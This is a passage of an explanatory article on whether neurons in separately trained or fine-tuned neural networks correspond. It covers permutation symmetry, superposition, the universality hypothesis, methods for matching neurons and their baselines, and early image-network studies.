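# Neuron correspondence between separately trained and fine-tuned neural networks

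## What would it mean for neurons in two networks to correspond?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which training sets using examples. Interpretability research tries to explain what such a network computes internally, often by identifying what individual neurons respond to, such as curves in a picture or text in French. Neuron correspondence is the question of whether a neuron that researchers understand in one network has a counterpart in another. If it does, they can apply the same explanation to both networks instead of starting again with each new model.

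A neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a separate weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is relu, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With relu, the neuron's output, or activation, for the input x is relu(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum and b is the bias. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Layers between the network's input and its output are hidden layers. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and is called a channel; here one channel counts as one neuron. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a neuron has one activation for each token, which is a word or a piece of one.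 A neuron's index is its position in the network, for example layer 10, neuron 52.

Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Two networks count as separately trained if their starting weights were drawn independently at random, even if their data and design are identical. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a trained network, called the base model, and continues training on new data or towards a new objective.

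### Why an index means nothing across separate runs

Take a network with one hidden layer of two neurons and no biases:

y = v₁·relu(w₁·x) + v₂·relu(w₂·x)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the incoming weights of the two neurons, and v₁ and v₂ are the outgoing weights, which set how much each activation contributes to the output y. Let w₁ = (1, −1), w₂ = (0, 2), v₁ = 3 and v₂ = −1. For the input x = (4, 1), neuron 1 has activation relu(4 − 1) = 3 and neuron 2 has activation relu(2) = 2, so y = 9 − 2 = 7. If we swap the two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights, neuron 1 has activation 2, neuron 2 has activation 3, and y = −2 + 9 = 7. The swap only reorders the terms of a sum, so the output stays the same for every input. Someone who compared the two versions index by index would conclude that both neurons had changed, although the networks compute the same function.

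This is permutation symmetry, and it holds for layers of any width. Suppose a network computes y = V·relu(Wx), with one row of W for each neuron, and P is a matrix that reorders those rows. Replacing W with PW and V with VPᵀ leaves the output unchanged, because relu acts on each coordinate separately, so relu(PWx) equals P·relu(Wx), and PᵀP cancels. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the derivation for deep networks with biases and credit the observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen. They calculate that even a small network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent versions.

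Training does not always put neurons in the same order, for two reasons given in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026). First, the usual initialization methods draw the starting weights of every neuron in a layer from the same distribution, so no index differs from any other before training. Second, gradient descent preserves the initial order, so if two neurons are swapped at the start, every later step is the same except that those two remain swapped. Training is therefore as likely to produce a curve detector at index 52 as at index 53, and neuron 52 of one network is no more likely to resemble neuron 52 of a separately trained network than to resemble any other neuron in that layer. A fine-tuned network, however, starts with its base model's ordering.

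Designers can also break the symmetry on purpose. In one scheme that Bürgin and colleagues analyse, some of each neuron's weights are fixed at random constants shared by all runs, and the fixed subset differs between neurons. Features may then appear at the same index in every run, depending on the data. A neuron that cannot read one pixel can often recover its value from correlated pixels. When it can, the neurons remain nearly interchangeable on the images the network is given.

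### Three claims that are easy to run together

Saying that two networks "have the same neurons" can mean at least three things. In the strictest sense, neurons at the same index respond alike, so the activation of neuron 52 in network A rises and falls with that of neuron 52 in network B. A same-index comparison tests this without any search. In a looser sense, each neuron in A has a counterpart somewhere in B, but its index isn't known beforehand. Such a pairing is called a unit correspondence. In the loosest sense, the layers being compared hold the same information in some form, so B's activations could in principle be computed from A's, perhaps by combining many neurons.

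The swapped pair above has perfect counterparts but fails the same-index test. Two networks can also share the same information without having matching neurons. Suppose A has one neuron whose activation a₁ measures the evidence for a cat and another whose activation a₂ measures the evidence for a car, while B's two neurons have activations b₁ = a₁ + a₂ and b₂ = a₁ + 2a₂. A's activations can be recovered from B's, since a₁ = 2b₁ − b₂ and a₂ = b₂ − b₁. But neither neuron in B responds only to cats, so an explanation of A's cat neuron doesn't apply to any single neuron in B.

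In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained image networks from different random starts and searched for the reordering of one network's neurons that best matched another's. They found that some neurons had close counterparts, and that some groups of neurons covered the same small space of patterns in both networks but divided it differently among their members.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, joined the early layers of one small image network to the later layers of another through a connecting layer. When the connecting layer could mix neurons freely, the hybrid was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale them, the hybrid lost more accuracy, but less than about ten percentage points at all but one layer. So one-to-one matching accounts for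 much of the relation between such networks, but the rest requires mixing neurons.

### Why single neurons and not other directions

If mixtures of neurons can carry the information just as well, why look at single neurons at all? A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is just the direction that puts all its weight on one axis.

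The axes are arbitrary in some parts of a network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read the embeddings by its inverse, can change the coordinates completely without changing the model's behavior.

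When a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, a later matrix can't undo every invertible mixing of the coordinates. Suppose a layer of two relu neurons receives the inputs (1, −1) and (1, −3). Relu turns both into (1, 0). If each pair is first replaced by its sum and difference, the inputs become (0, 2) and (−2, 4), and relu gives (0, 2) and (0, 4). To undo the mixing, a later matrix would have to send both of these points to (1, 0), which is impossible because doubling a matrix's input doubles its output. Godfrey and colleagues work out which transformations can be undone after various nonlinearities. For relu, these are only reorderings and multiplications by positive numbers, while with no nonlinearity, any invertible mixing can be undone. Elhage and colleagues call axes that the design singles out in this way a privileged basis, and generally reserve the word "neuron" for them.

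Experiments support the idea that the nonlinearity is responsible. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many coordinates of an image network's layer lined up with a human-labelled concept, then rotated the axes and counted again. In a standard ResNet-50, the count fell as the axes turned away from the neurons. It did not fall in a version without the relu at that point, although that version had far fewer concept-aligned coordinates to begin with. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small image-reconstruction networks with activation functions that favoured directions other than the ordinary axes. After training, the activations clustered around the favoured directions rather than the ordinary axes. In *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, Bird (2026) describes functions that remove the preference entirely by changing only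 the length of the activation vector and treating all directions alike. No axis is special in such a layer, so it makes little sense to ask for the counterpart of neuron 52.

Under strong assumptions, the nonlinearity forces networks that share information to have matching neurons. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call two layers weakly aligned when a linear mixture plus a constant shift maps the pre-nonlinearity values of one exactly onto those of the other. Layers are strongly aligned when their neurons match one to one, up to order and scale. They prove that weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, provided that the task uses every neuron in that earlier layer. For relu, this means that each neuron's pre-nonlinearity value is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and that the next layer depends on its output.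 Each such neuron creates a bend in the next layer's response where this value crosses zero. A linear mixture cannot remove these bends, so they must occur at the same inputs in both networks. If solving the task requires only m of the layer's d neurons, the theorem guarantees matches for at least a fraction m/d of them.

The premise is hard to meet. Yamins and Nayebi note that two real representations are almost never exactly equivalent in this sense, so they add approximate versions. Networks in practical use also tend to have more neurons than the task needs, which weakens the guarantee.

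### Mixed neurons and superposition

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but they often don't. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a dog's snout or a particular person's name, though Elhage and colleagues concede that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite this neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than a subtle feature that cats and cars share.

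The leading explanation is superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap. Olah and colleagues traced a case in InceptionV1 where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network needs fewer neurons.

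Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a model small enough to inspect completely, which had to represent five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the model stored only the two most important ones, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rarely active features are seldom active together, so overlap between them causes little error.

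Two networks can pack the same features into their neurons in different ways, which makes correspondence harder to detect. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write a layer's activations as y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n features and the matrix A packs them into m neurons, with m smaller than n. Two networks can have the same z but different A. If the two packings are random and unrelated, standard similarity scores for whole layers are close to m/n when m is much smaller than n. With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, the score is about 0.1 even though the networks' features are identical. The features can still be recovered if few enough are active at once, but this takes a nonlinear procedure, which linear comparisons don't include. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated packings are the worst case, since networks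 of similar design may well pack features in similar ways. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) extends the argument to scores that pair up individual neurons, which can also fall when only the packing differs. Failing to find a neuron's counterpart is therefore weak evidence that the other network lacks the feature.

### The universality hypothesis

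The broadest claim about what networks have in common is the universality hypothesis of Olah and colleagues: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They called the hypothesis deliberately speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had mostly found two kinds of low-level detector, for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image networks of different design. They also warned that the earlier evidence from correlations could mislead, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate strongly despite being different features. They wrote that researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, but would have to concentrate on a handful of important models if it were mostly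 false.

Since a feature in this hypothesis is a direction, and only sometimes a neuron, universality could hold for features and fail for neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, separate four notions that the single word covers:

- Functional universality: two networks, or parts of them, turn the same inputs into the same outputs, for instance the same predictions of the next word.
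- Algorithmic universality: they reach those outputs by the same steps. Two networks that sort lists might or might not have learned the same sorting method.
- Representational universality: their internal states contain the same information, such as the position of each word in the text.
- Implementation universality: individual components do the same specialised job, as when each network has a neuron for French.

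Of the four kinds of universality, implementation universality is the one that concerns neurons. It corresponds to the claim that a neuron in one network has a counterpart somewhere in the other. Representational universality is the claim that the two networks share information. None of the four requires neuron indices to match.

Gurnee and colleagues also describe universality as a matter of degree, always measured across a particular change in random seed, model size, data, or training, the last of which includes fine-tuning. They studied a new seed, which they considered the smallest of these changes, and found that only 1–5% of neurons passed their test. For neurons, it is less clear that a new seed is a smaller change than fine-tuning. A new seed keeps the data and objective the same but reshuffles every neuron's index, whereas fine-tuning may change both the data and the objective but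 starts from the original network's neuron order.

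## How is the match between two neurons measured?

The usual way to compare two neurons is to run the same inputs through both networks and check whether the two activations rise and fall together. Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, follow Li and colleagues in representing each neuron as a list of its activations, one for each input. A layer of p neurons run on n inputs becomes a table with n rows and p columns, and comparing two layers means comparing the columns of their tables.

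### Lining up the inputs

Each row must refer to the same thing in both tables. This is easy for two image networks of the same design, where a row is one position in one image. It is harder for language models, because each family has its own tokenizer, which can split the same text into different tokens. Gurnee and colleagues named this as an obstacle to comparing model families.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compare neurons across models with different tokenizers by splitting the text only where both tokenizers place a boundary, then averaging each neuron's activations over the tokens in each piece. Suppose one model splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness", and the other splits it into "un" and "happiness". The comparison uses the two pieces "un" and "happiness", and the activation of a neuron in the first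 model for "happiness" is the average of its activations for "happi" and "ness". If the neuron fires only on "ness", averaging halves its activation, which can weaken a match that would otherwise be close.

Image transformers divide a picture into a grid of patches, and the grids of two models may differ in size. Dravid and colleagues resize one grid to fit the other by interpolating between neighbouring values. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), a search for shared neurons across eight image models, uses the same method. Some of those models generate images instead of classifying them. A generator has activations only for the images it produces, so a classifier being compared with it has to process those same images.

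### Correlation

Once the rows line up, the standard measure is the Pearson correlation. For a neuron with activations a₁, a₂, … and another with activations b₁, b₂, …, it is

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √( Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(bₜ − b̄)² )

where ā and b̄ are the two neurons' average activations and the sums run over all rows t. The result is 1 if one neuron's activation is always a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, and close to 0 if there is no linear relation between them. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. The next layer can undo any positive rescaling of a relu neuron, so a difference in scale alone says nothing about whether two neurons do the same job.

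Correlation can miss a nonlinear relation between two neurons' activations. To check for this, Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one activation reduces uncertainty about the other, whatever the shape of the relation. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

GPT-2 medium, one of the language models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 98,304 neurons. Comparing every neuron in one such model with every neuron in another takes about 9.7 billion correlations, each a simple calculation but over millions of tokens. Li and colleagues compared only neurons in the same layer, which takes less computation but assumes that a neuron's counterpart is at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues searched all layers, as did Dravid and colleagues.

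### Four ways to choose the pairs

The correlations still don't determine which neurons count as a pair. Take two networks with three neurons each and these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Four common rules give four different answers:

| Rule | Pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same index | A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 | 0.40 |
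| Best match | A1–B2, A2–B2, A3–B1 | 0.67 |
| One-to-one assignment | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.57 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | A1–B2 | 0.90 |

A same-index comparison reads off the diagonal of the table, which is an arbitrary set of pairs unless the networks share starting weights.

The best-match rule matches each neuron in A to its most correlated neuron in B, so two neurons in A can have the same match, as A1 and A2 do here. The result also depends on the direction of the search. When the search starts from B, the best matches are A2, A1 and A3, with a mean of 0.57 instead of 0.67.

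One-to-one assignment matches each neuron in one network to exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation. The number of possible pairings grows too quickly with the number of neurons to try them all, but standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best one efficiently. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) uses this algorithm and also lets a coordinate match the negative of another. This makes sense for coordinates that can take either sign, but flipping the sign of a ReLU neuron changes what the network computes.

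One-to-one assignment can force bad pairs. Li and colleagues suggest a case in which one network uses six neurons to cover a range of human faces and another uses five. Five of the six have good matches, but the sixth must be paired with an almost unrelated neuron. Best match would show that the sixth also resembles one of the five, but it would hide the fact that the networks use different numbers of neurons for faces.

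This problem is worse when the networks have different widths. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) describes two three-neuron networks, X and Y, that are uncorrelated with each other, and a six-neuron network, Z, that contains a perfect counterpart for every neuron in both. Best match therefore scores both X and Y as 1 against Z, although X and Y have nothing in common. Under this rule, a wide network generally looks similar to any other network.

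The alternative, soft matching, allows a neuron to divide its weight among several partners but requires all neurons in the same network to have equal total weight. Each neuron in X has a weight of 1/3 and each neuron in Z can receive only 1/6, so half of X's weight has to go to neurons in Z that are unrelated to it, and the score is 0.5. When the networks have the same number of neurons, soft matching reduces to one-to-one assignment.

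The mutual-nearest-neighbour rule keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. In the example, A2's best match is B2, but B2's best match is A1, so A2 has no partner. A3's best match is B1, but B1's best match is A2, so A3 has no partner either. Leaving neurons unmatched is useful when many have no counterpart, but the rule also discards near-duplicates such as A2, despite its correlation of 0.8 with B2. *Rosetta Neurons* handles duplicates by matching a model against itself and grouping similar neurons.

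Two neurons can be each other's best match even if their correlation is low. If the correlation between A3 and B1 were 0.1 instead of 0.3, A3 and B3 would become each other's best match with a correlation of only 0.2.

### How high a correlation chance can produce

The best-match correlation is the highest of many correlations, so it can be large by chance. For two unrelated neurons and n independent inputs, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs. The highest of 100,000 such correlations will typically be more than four standard deviations above zero, so a neuron with no counterpart would still have a best-match correlation of about 0.4. With 10,000 inputs, this falls to about 0.04. A same-index comparison avoids the problem because it uses only one correlation per neuron.

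Measuring correlations over more inputs doesn't remove the effect of shared information. Suppose the activations of a layer in B vary equally in 100 independent directions, and one of those directions matches neuron A1 perfectly. If B's 4,000 neurons point in random directions, their correlations with A1 have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the highest is about 0.35, even with a billion inputs. The layer contains A1's signal, but no single neuron in it computes that signal.

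Researchers therefore compare their results with baselines, each of which preserves some possible sources of a high correlation and removes others.

Gurnee and colleagues multiply a layer's activations by a matrix of random numbers, which is approximately a rotation, to produce as many random mixtures as the layer has neurons. The mixtures carry the same information as the neurons but have no special relation to the neuron axes. If neurons in A correlate no better with real neurons in B than with these mixtures, the networks may share information, but there is no evidence that they share neurons. Khosla and Williams turn one layer's axes in small steps from their original position to a random one. In image networks, they found that the matching score fell steadily along the way, which is evidence that the original axes line up across networks.

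Dravid and colleagues use two other baselines. In one, they shuffle the rows of one network's table before computing correlations. Each neuron keeps its activation values, including any rare and extreme ones, but they are no longer paired with the other network's values for the same inputs. Any remaining matches must come from the distributions of activations or from the search itself. Across their model pairs, roughly 20 to 100 mutual pairs remained. Rotating a layer doesn't control for the distributions in the same way, because a mixture of many neurons usually has a smoother distribution than a neuron that is silent on most inputs and occasionally fires strongly.

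The other baseline applies the same procedure to untrained networks. Even with random weights, a network passes on some properties of its input, so two neurons could match without having learned anything. In Pythia, a family of language models, two untrained networks had between 51 and 143 mutual pairs of neurons, with no clear trend as the number of neurons rose from 3,072 to 98,304. After training, the smallest models had 517 mutual pairs and the largest had 5,178. The untrained count is about 10% of the trained count in the smallest models and 2% in the largest, so the baseline matters most for small networks.

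### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues build the rotated baseline into a single score for each neuron. Let ρ(i, j) be the correlation between neuron i in the first model and neuron j in another model m, and let ρ̄(i, j) be its correlation with the j-th mixture from the rotated layers of m. The highest ρ measures the best real match, and the highest ρ̄ measures how well a search among random mixtures would do. Subtracting one from the other, then averaging over the set M of other models, gives the excess correlation:

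ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) · Σ over m in M of [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j) ]

Both searches use the same text and the same number of candidates, so picking the highest value inflates both terms, and the inflation largely cancels.

Suppose a neuron's best matches in four other models have correlations of 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75, and its best matches among the rotated mixtures have correlations of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The averages are 0.80 and 0.25, so the excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, so they would count this one as universal.

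Subtracting the baseline can rule out a neuron that has a nearly perfect counterpart in every model. If its correlation were 0.95 and its baseline 0.50, the excess would be only 0.45, and the neuron would fail. This could happen if the neuron tracked something that accounts for much of the layer's activity, since many random mixtures would then track it too. A low excess correlation can therefore mean either that a neuron has no close counterpart or that random mixtures match it almost as well.

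Averaging a neuron's correlations over models could also hide the lack of a counterpart in one of them. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues took each neuron's best-match correlation in each of the four other models and subtracted the lowest from the highest. The difference averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for those that passed the threshold, so a neuron with a good match in one model usually had about as good a match in the others.

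### How thresholds and inputs change the answer

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that each 0.1 increase in the threshold roughly halved the share of neurons that counted as universal. They measured excess correlation in five separately trained copies of GPT-2 small, three quarters of the way through training. The share was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5, and 2.41% with 0.6.

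Studies that use the same threshold can still report different percentages of universal neurons, so a percentage means little without the number of tokens and the way the models were compared. Gurnee and colleagues reported 4.16% for GPT-2 small at a threshold of 0.5. They used 100 million tokens, where Nandan and colleagues used 5 million, and they averaged the excess over four other models instead of judging each pair of models separately.

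The mutual-nearest-neighbour rule has a setting, k, in place of a correlation threshold. Two neurons match if each is among the other's k best matches, so k = 1 requires each to be the other's single best match. *Rosetta Neurons* uses k = 5, while Dravid and colleagues normally use k = 1. In the three-neuron example, raising k from 1 to 2 increases the number of pairs from one to five. Dravid and colleagues also found more pairs as k rose, but k barely affected how the count grew with model size.

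The correlation between two neurons also depends on the text used to measure it. Suppose neuron A fires with strength 1 on French text and on computer code, while neuron B fires with strength 1 only on French. If 10% of the tokens are French, the correlation is 1 when none of the tokens are code, 0.67 when 10% are code, and 0.41 when 30% are code. A high correlation on one collection of text is therefore evidence that two neurons behave alike on that kind of text, but they may still respond differently to features the collection doesn't contain.

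Dravid and colleagues tested how the number of inputs affects matching. For one pair of language models, they varied the text from a thousand to 100 million tokens, and the set of matched neurons became more stable as the amount grew. They chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and the amount of computation. For image models, they also compared real photographs with generated images. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated ones yielded about 93% as many matches as the real ones. The kind of image also affected which neurons matched, as only about 80% of all the matches found with either kind were found with both.

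### Other ways to compare neurons

Some methods measure agreement between groups of neurons. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted combination of neurons in each layer so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further combinations. It can detect shared information that no single pair of neurons shows, but because it compares combinations, it can't establish that single neurons correspond. It can also easily fit noise. With more neurons than inputs, it can find perfect correlations between two tables of random numbers. Uriot and Izzo reduce this risk by first discarding directions in which activations vary little, or by penalizing large weights. Their results were sensitive to how many directions they kept.

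A more intuitive approach is to compare the inputs that activate two neurons most strongly. If the same 20 sentences rank highest for both, the neurons seem to do the same thing. But a neuron's top inputs show only a tiny part of its behaviour, and they depend heavily on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. The sentences that activated it most strongly suggested a different meaning in each of three datasets. Two neurons could therefore share their top inputs in one dataset and have quite different ones in another.

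Short lists also make neurons look simpler. Dravid and colleagues gave an AI model the images that most activated a neuron and asked whether they showed a single visual feature. As they increased the number of images from 2 to 50, the model judged fewer neurons to have a single feature.

Researchers can also give each neuron a concept label, such as "French text" or "dog's head", and compare the labels. This lets them compare networks without running them on the same inputs, but each neuron needs a suitable label. *Rosetta Neurons* points out that an earlier labelling method for image networks needed annotated images and could find only concepts from a list fixed in advance. Correlation isn't limited to such a list, and the matches it found included neurons for shading and contours. Khosla and Williams say that most hidden neurons have no meaning that people can easily name, even though networks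 need them to perform well.

A single label can also describe a neuron poorly. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) criticizes methods that assign a whole neuron to one concept, and found that different concepts tended to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron, with little overlap. A label based on the highest activations would miss a concept that produces moderate ones.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how well a label fits a neuron by calculating how much of the variance in the neuron's activation the label explains. Dravid and colleagues tested the AI model's descriptions by showing it a neuron's top 20 images, then asking it to pick out five further strongly activating images from a set of ten. It classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, but missed about three in ten of the activating ones.

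Comparing weights directly avoids having to choose inputs. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the sum of the products of corresponding weights divided by the product of the two weight vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In separately trained networks, cosine similarity makes sense only where each position in the input represents the same thing in both networks, as it does for pixels in the first layer. Suppose one network's earlier layer outputs (curve, colour) and the other's outputs (colour, curve). A neuron that responds only to curves has incoming weights (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second, so the cosine similarity is 0 even though the neurons do the same thing. Between a base model and its fine-tuned copy, the inputs at least start out in the same order.

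Comparing weights can show differences between neurons in the same network that comparing activations misses. Gurnee and colleagues noticed many neurons that seemed to be duplicates, but very few had nearly identical weights. One explanation they consider is that these neurons respond similarly to common features but differently to rare ones.

Comparing two neurons by eye from their feature visualisations can be misleading. Feature visualisation produces an image for each neuron by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that these images can change completely while the network's behaviour on ordinary photographs stays almost the same.

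Their first demonstration used InceptionV1, with one neuron that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts. They trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the artificial images produced during visualisation. For a photograph, the classifier's output blocked the donut signal and let the feather signal through to a new neuron. For an artificial image, it did the reverse. The new neuron therefore responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a donut. Repeating the circuit let them rearrange the visualisations of the entire final layer. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

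A second method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that visualisation usually drives neurons to much higher activations than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues modified each neuron in one layer of a ResNet-50 by adding a component that stayed at zero for photographs and switched on only at those higher activations. All 512 neurons in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

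Both demonstrations require someone to alter the network, which Geirhos and colleagues say may rarely be a realistic threat, so they also tested ordinary networks. They found that, through much of the network, a visualisation for a class such as "cat" did not activate the same neurons as photographs of cats. They still regard visualisation as a useful tool. But whether two neurons' visualisations look alike is only weak evidence of whether the neurons respond alike to photographs.

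## Do separately trained image networks learn the same neurons?

In 2015, Li and colleagues gave the first detailed answer to this question, finding that some neurons recur and many don't. They trained four copies of a convolutional network on ImageNet, using a design similar to AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier. The copies had the same layers and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. All four had accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%, so a poorly trained copy can't explain the differences between their neurons.

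Li and colleagues recorded each neuron's activations over the whole validation set and compared neurons in the same layer of two copies. The best pairs in the first layer had correlations near 1, and the worst had correlations of about 0.3. Many first-layer neurons detect edges at a particular angle or patches of one colour, and both copies had nearly identical versions of these. For most neurons, the best match and the one-to-one assignment picked the same partner. But the share of neurons with no good partner rose steeply with depth:

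| Convolutional layer | Neurons | No match above 0.5 | Prediction error using all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 |

The last column comes from a follow-up experiment, which tested whether a few neurons in the other network could together match a neuron that has no single counterpart. Li and colleagues predicted each neuron's activation from a weighted sum of the activations of all the neurons in the same layer of the other network. They then added a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, so that only the most useful neurons keep a nonzero weight.

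In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted each target neuron almost as well as all 256, with an error of 0.392 instead of 0.372. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 for all 96. In a separate clustering analysis, some groups of neurons divided the same patterns differently. For example, four neurons in one copy and three in another all responded to green objects.

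The results for deeper layers are harder to interpret. The heaviest penalty removed nearly all the weights and gave an error of around 0.5 in every layer, so 0.5 is roughly the error from predicting nothing. In layers 4 and 5, using every neuron was barely better. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the copies had learned different things there or whether their fitting procedure had failed. Their results suggest that the procedure was at least part of the problem. In layer 5, a moderate penalty lowered the error from 0.484 to 0.436. The same weights were available without the penalty, so the procedure had missed a better mapping.

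Li and colleagues only tentatively linked the poor match in the middle layers to earlier work, which had found that these layers are also unusually hard to optimise in such networks. They also suggested that some features are rare and that a network does not always learn them.

Even matching neurons could differ in how strongly they responded. In the second layer, the most active detector of horizontal lines in one copy had an average activation of 122, while similar neurons in two other copies averaged about 27. Li and colleagues did not compare their matches with random mixtures of neurons, but Khosla and Williams later did so for image networks in their rotation experiments.

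### A stricter test that found almost no matches

Three years later, a group that included one of Li's co-authors reached a much more negative result. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared groups of neurons as well as single ones. In their definition, group X in one network matches group Y in another if weighted sums of Y's activations reproduce every neuron in X, and vice versa, with an error for each neuron of no more than a chosen fraction, ε, of the size of its activations. The next layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, so two groups that match exactly give it the same information. The cat and car neurons from the first section would match perfectly as pairs.

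To find the largest match between two layers, Wang and colleagues start with all the neurons in both. They delete any neuron that the remaining neurons in the other layer can't reproduce, and repeat until no more neurons can be deleted this way. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts for each setting, using two common designs, VGG and ResNet, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. Most convolutional layers had very low similarity scores, and in deep networks the scores were almost zero. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, which they attributed to the networks receiving the same images and having to give nearly the same answers. In their ImageNet experiment, where accuracy was relatively low, the layers near the output were not similar either. They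 also searched for the smallest matching groups of neurons and found very few small ones, even near the input and output.

This result and the near-perfect pairs of 2015 can both hold, though they seem to contradict each other. For example, let p, q and r be three unrelated signals that vary equally around zero. Network A has neurons a₁ = p and a₂ = q, and network B has neurons b₁ = p + q and b₂ = r. Both a₁ and a₂ have a correlation of 0.71 with b₁, so each has a match above 0.5.

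The closest that B's neurons can get to a₁ is half of b₁, which leaves an error of 0.71 times the size of a₁. With any tolerance below that, the deletion procedure removes a₁, and it removes a₂ for the same reason. Together, a₁ and a₂ reproduced b₁ exactly, but without them b₁ is removed too. The procedure also removes b₂, which never resembled anything in A, so no neurons remain and the score is zero.

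The tolerance also makes the test much stricter than a correlation threshold. For activations centred on zero, a correlation of r with a single counterpart leaves an error of √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.9 leaves an error of 0.44, and an error of 0.2 requires a correlation of about 0.98. The two studies are compatible if many neurons have a recognisable counterpart but very few can be reproduced almost exactly.

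Two networks can score zero and still behave the same. In the example, if A's next layer adds a₁ and a₂ while B's next layer uses only b₁, both networks output p + q. Johnson (2019) raised this objection in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*. The objection is sound, although his numerical example wrongly gives the second network's outputs as zeros instead of 1 and −1.

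Johnson's other argument is weaker. He notes that the hidden activations in each of his two networks span a line, and that any two lines have the same algebraic structure. By that standard, any two layers with the same number of independent directions would count as equivalent, whatever their neurons responded to. Wang and colleagues had left open whether the networks learned different representations or the measure was poor.

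### Shared neurons in different kinds of model

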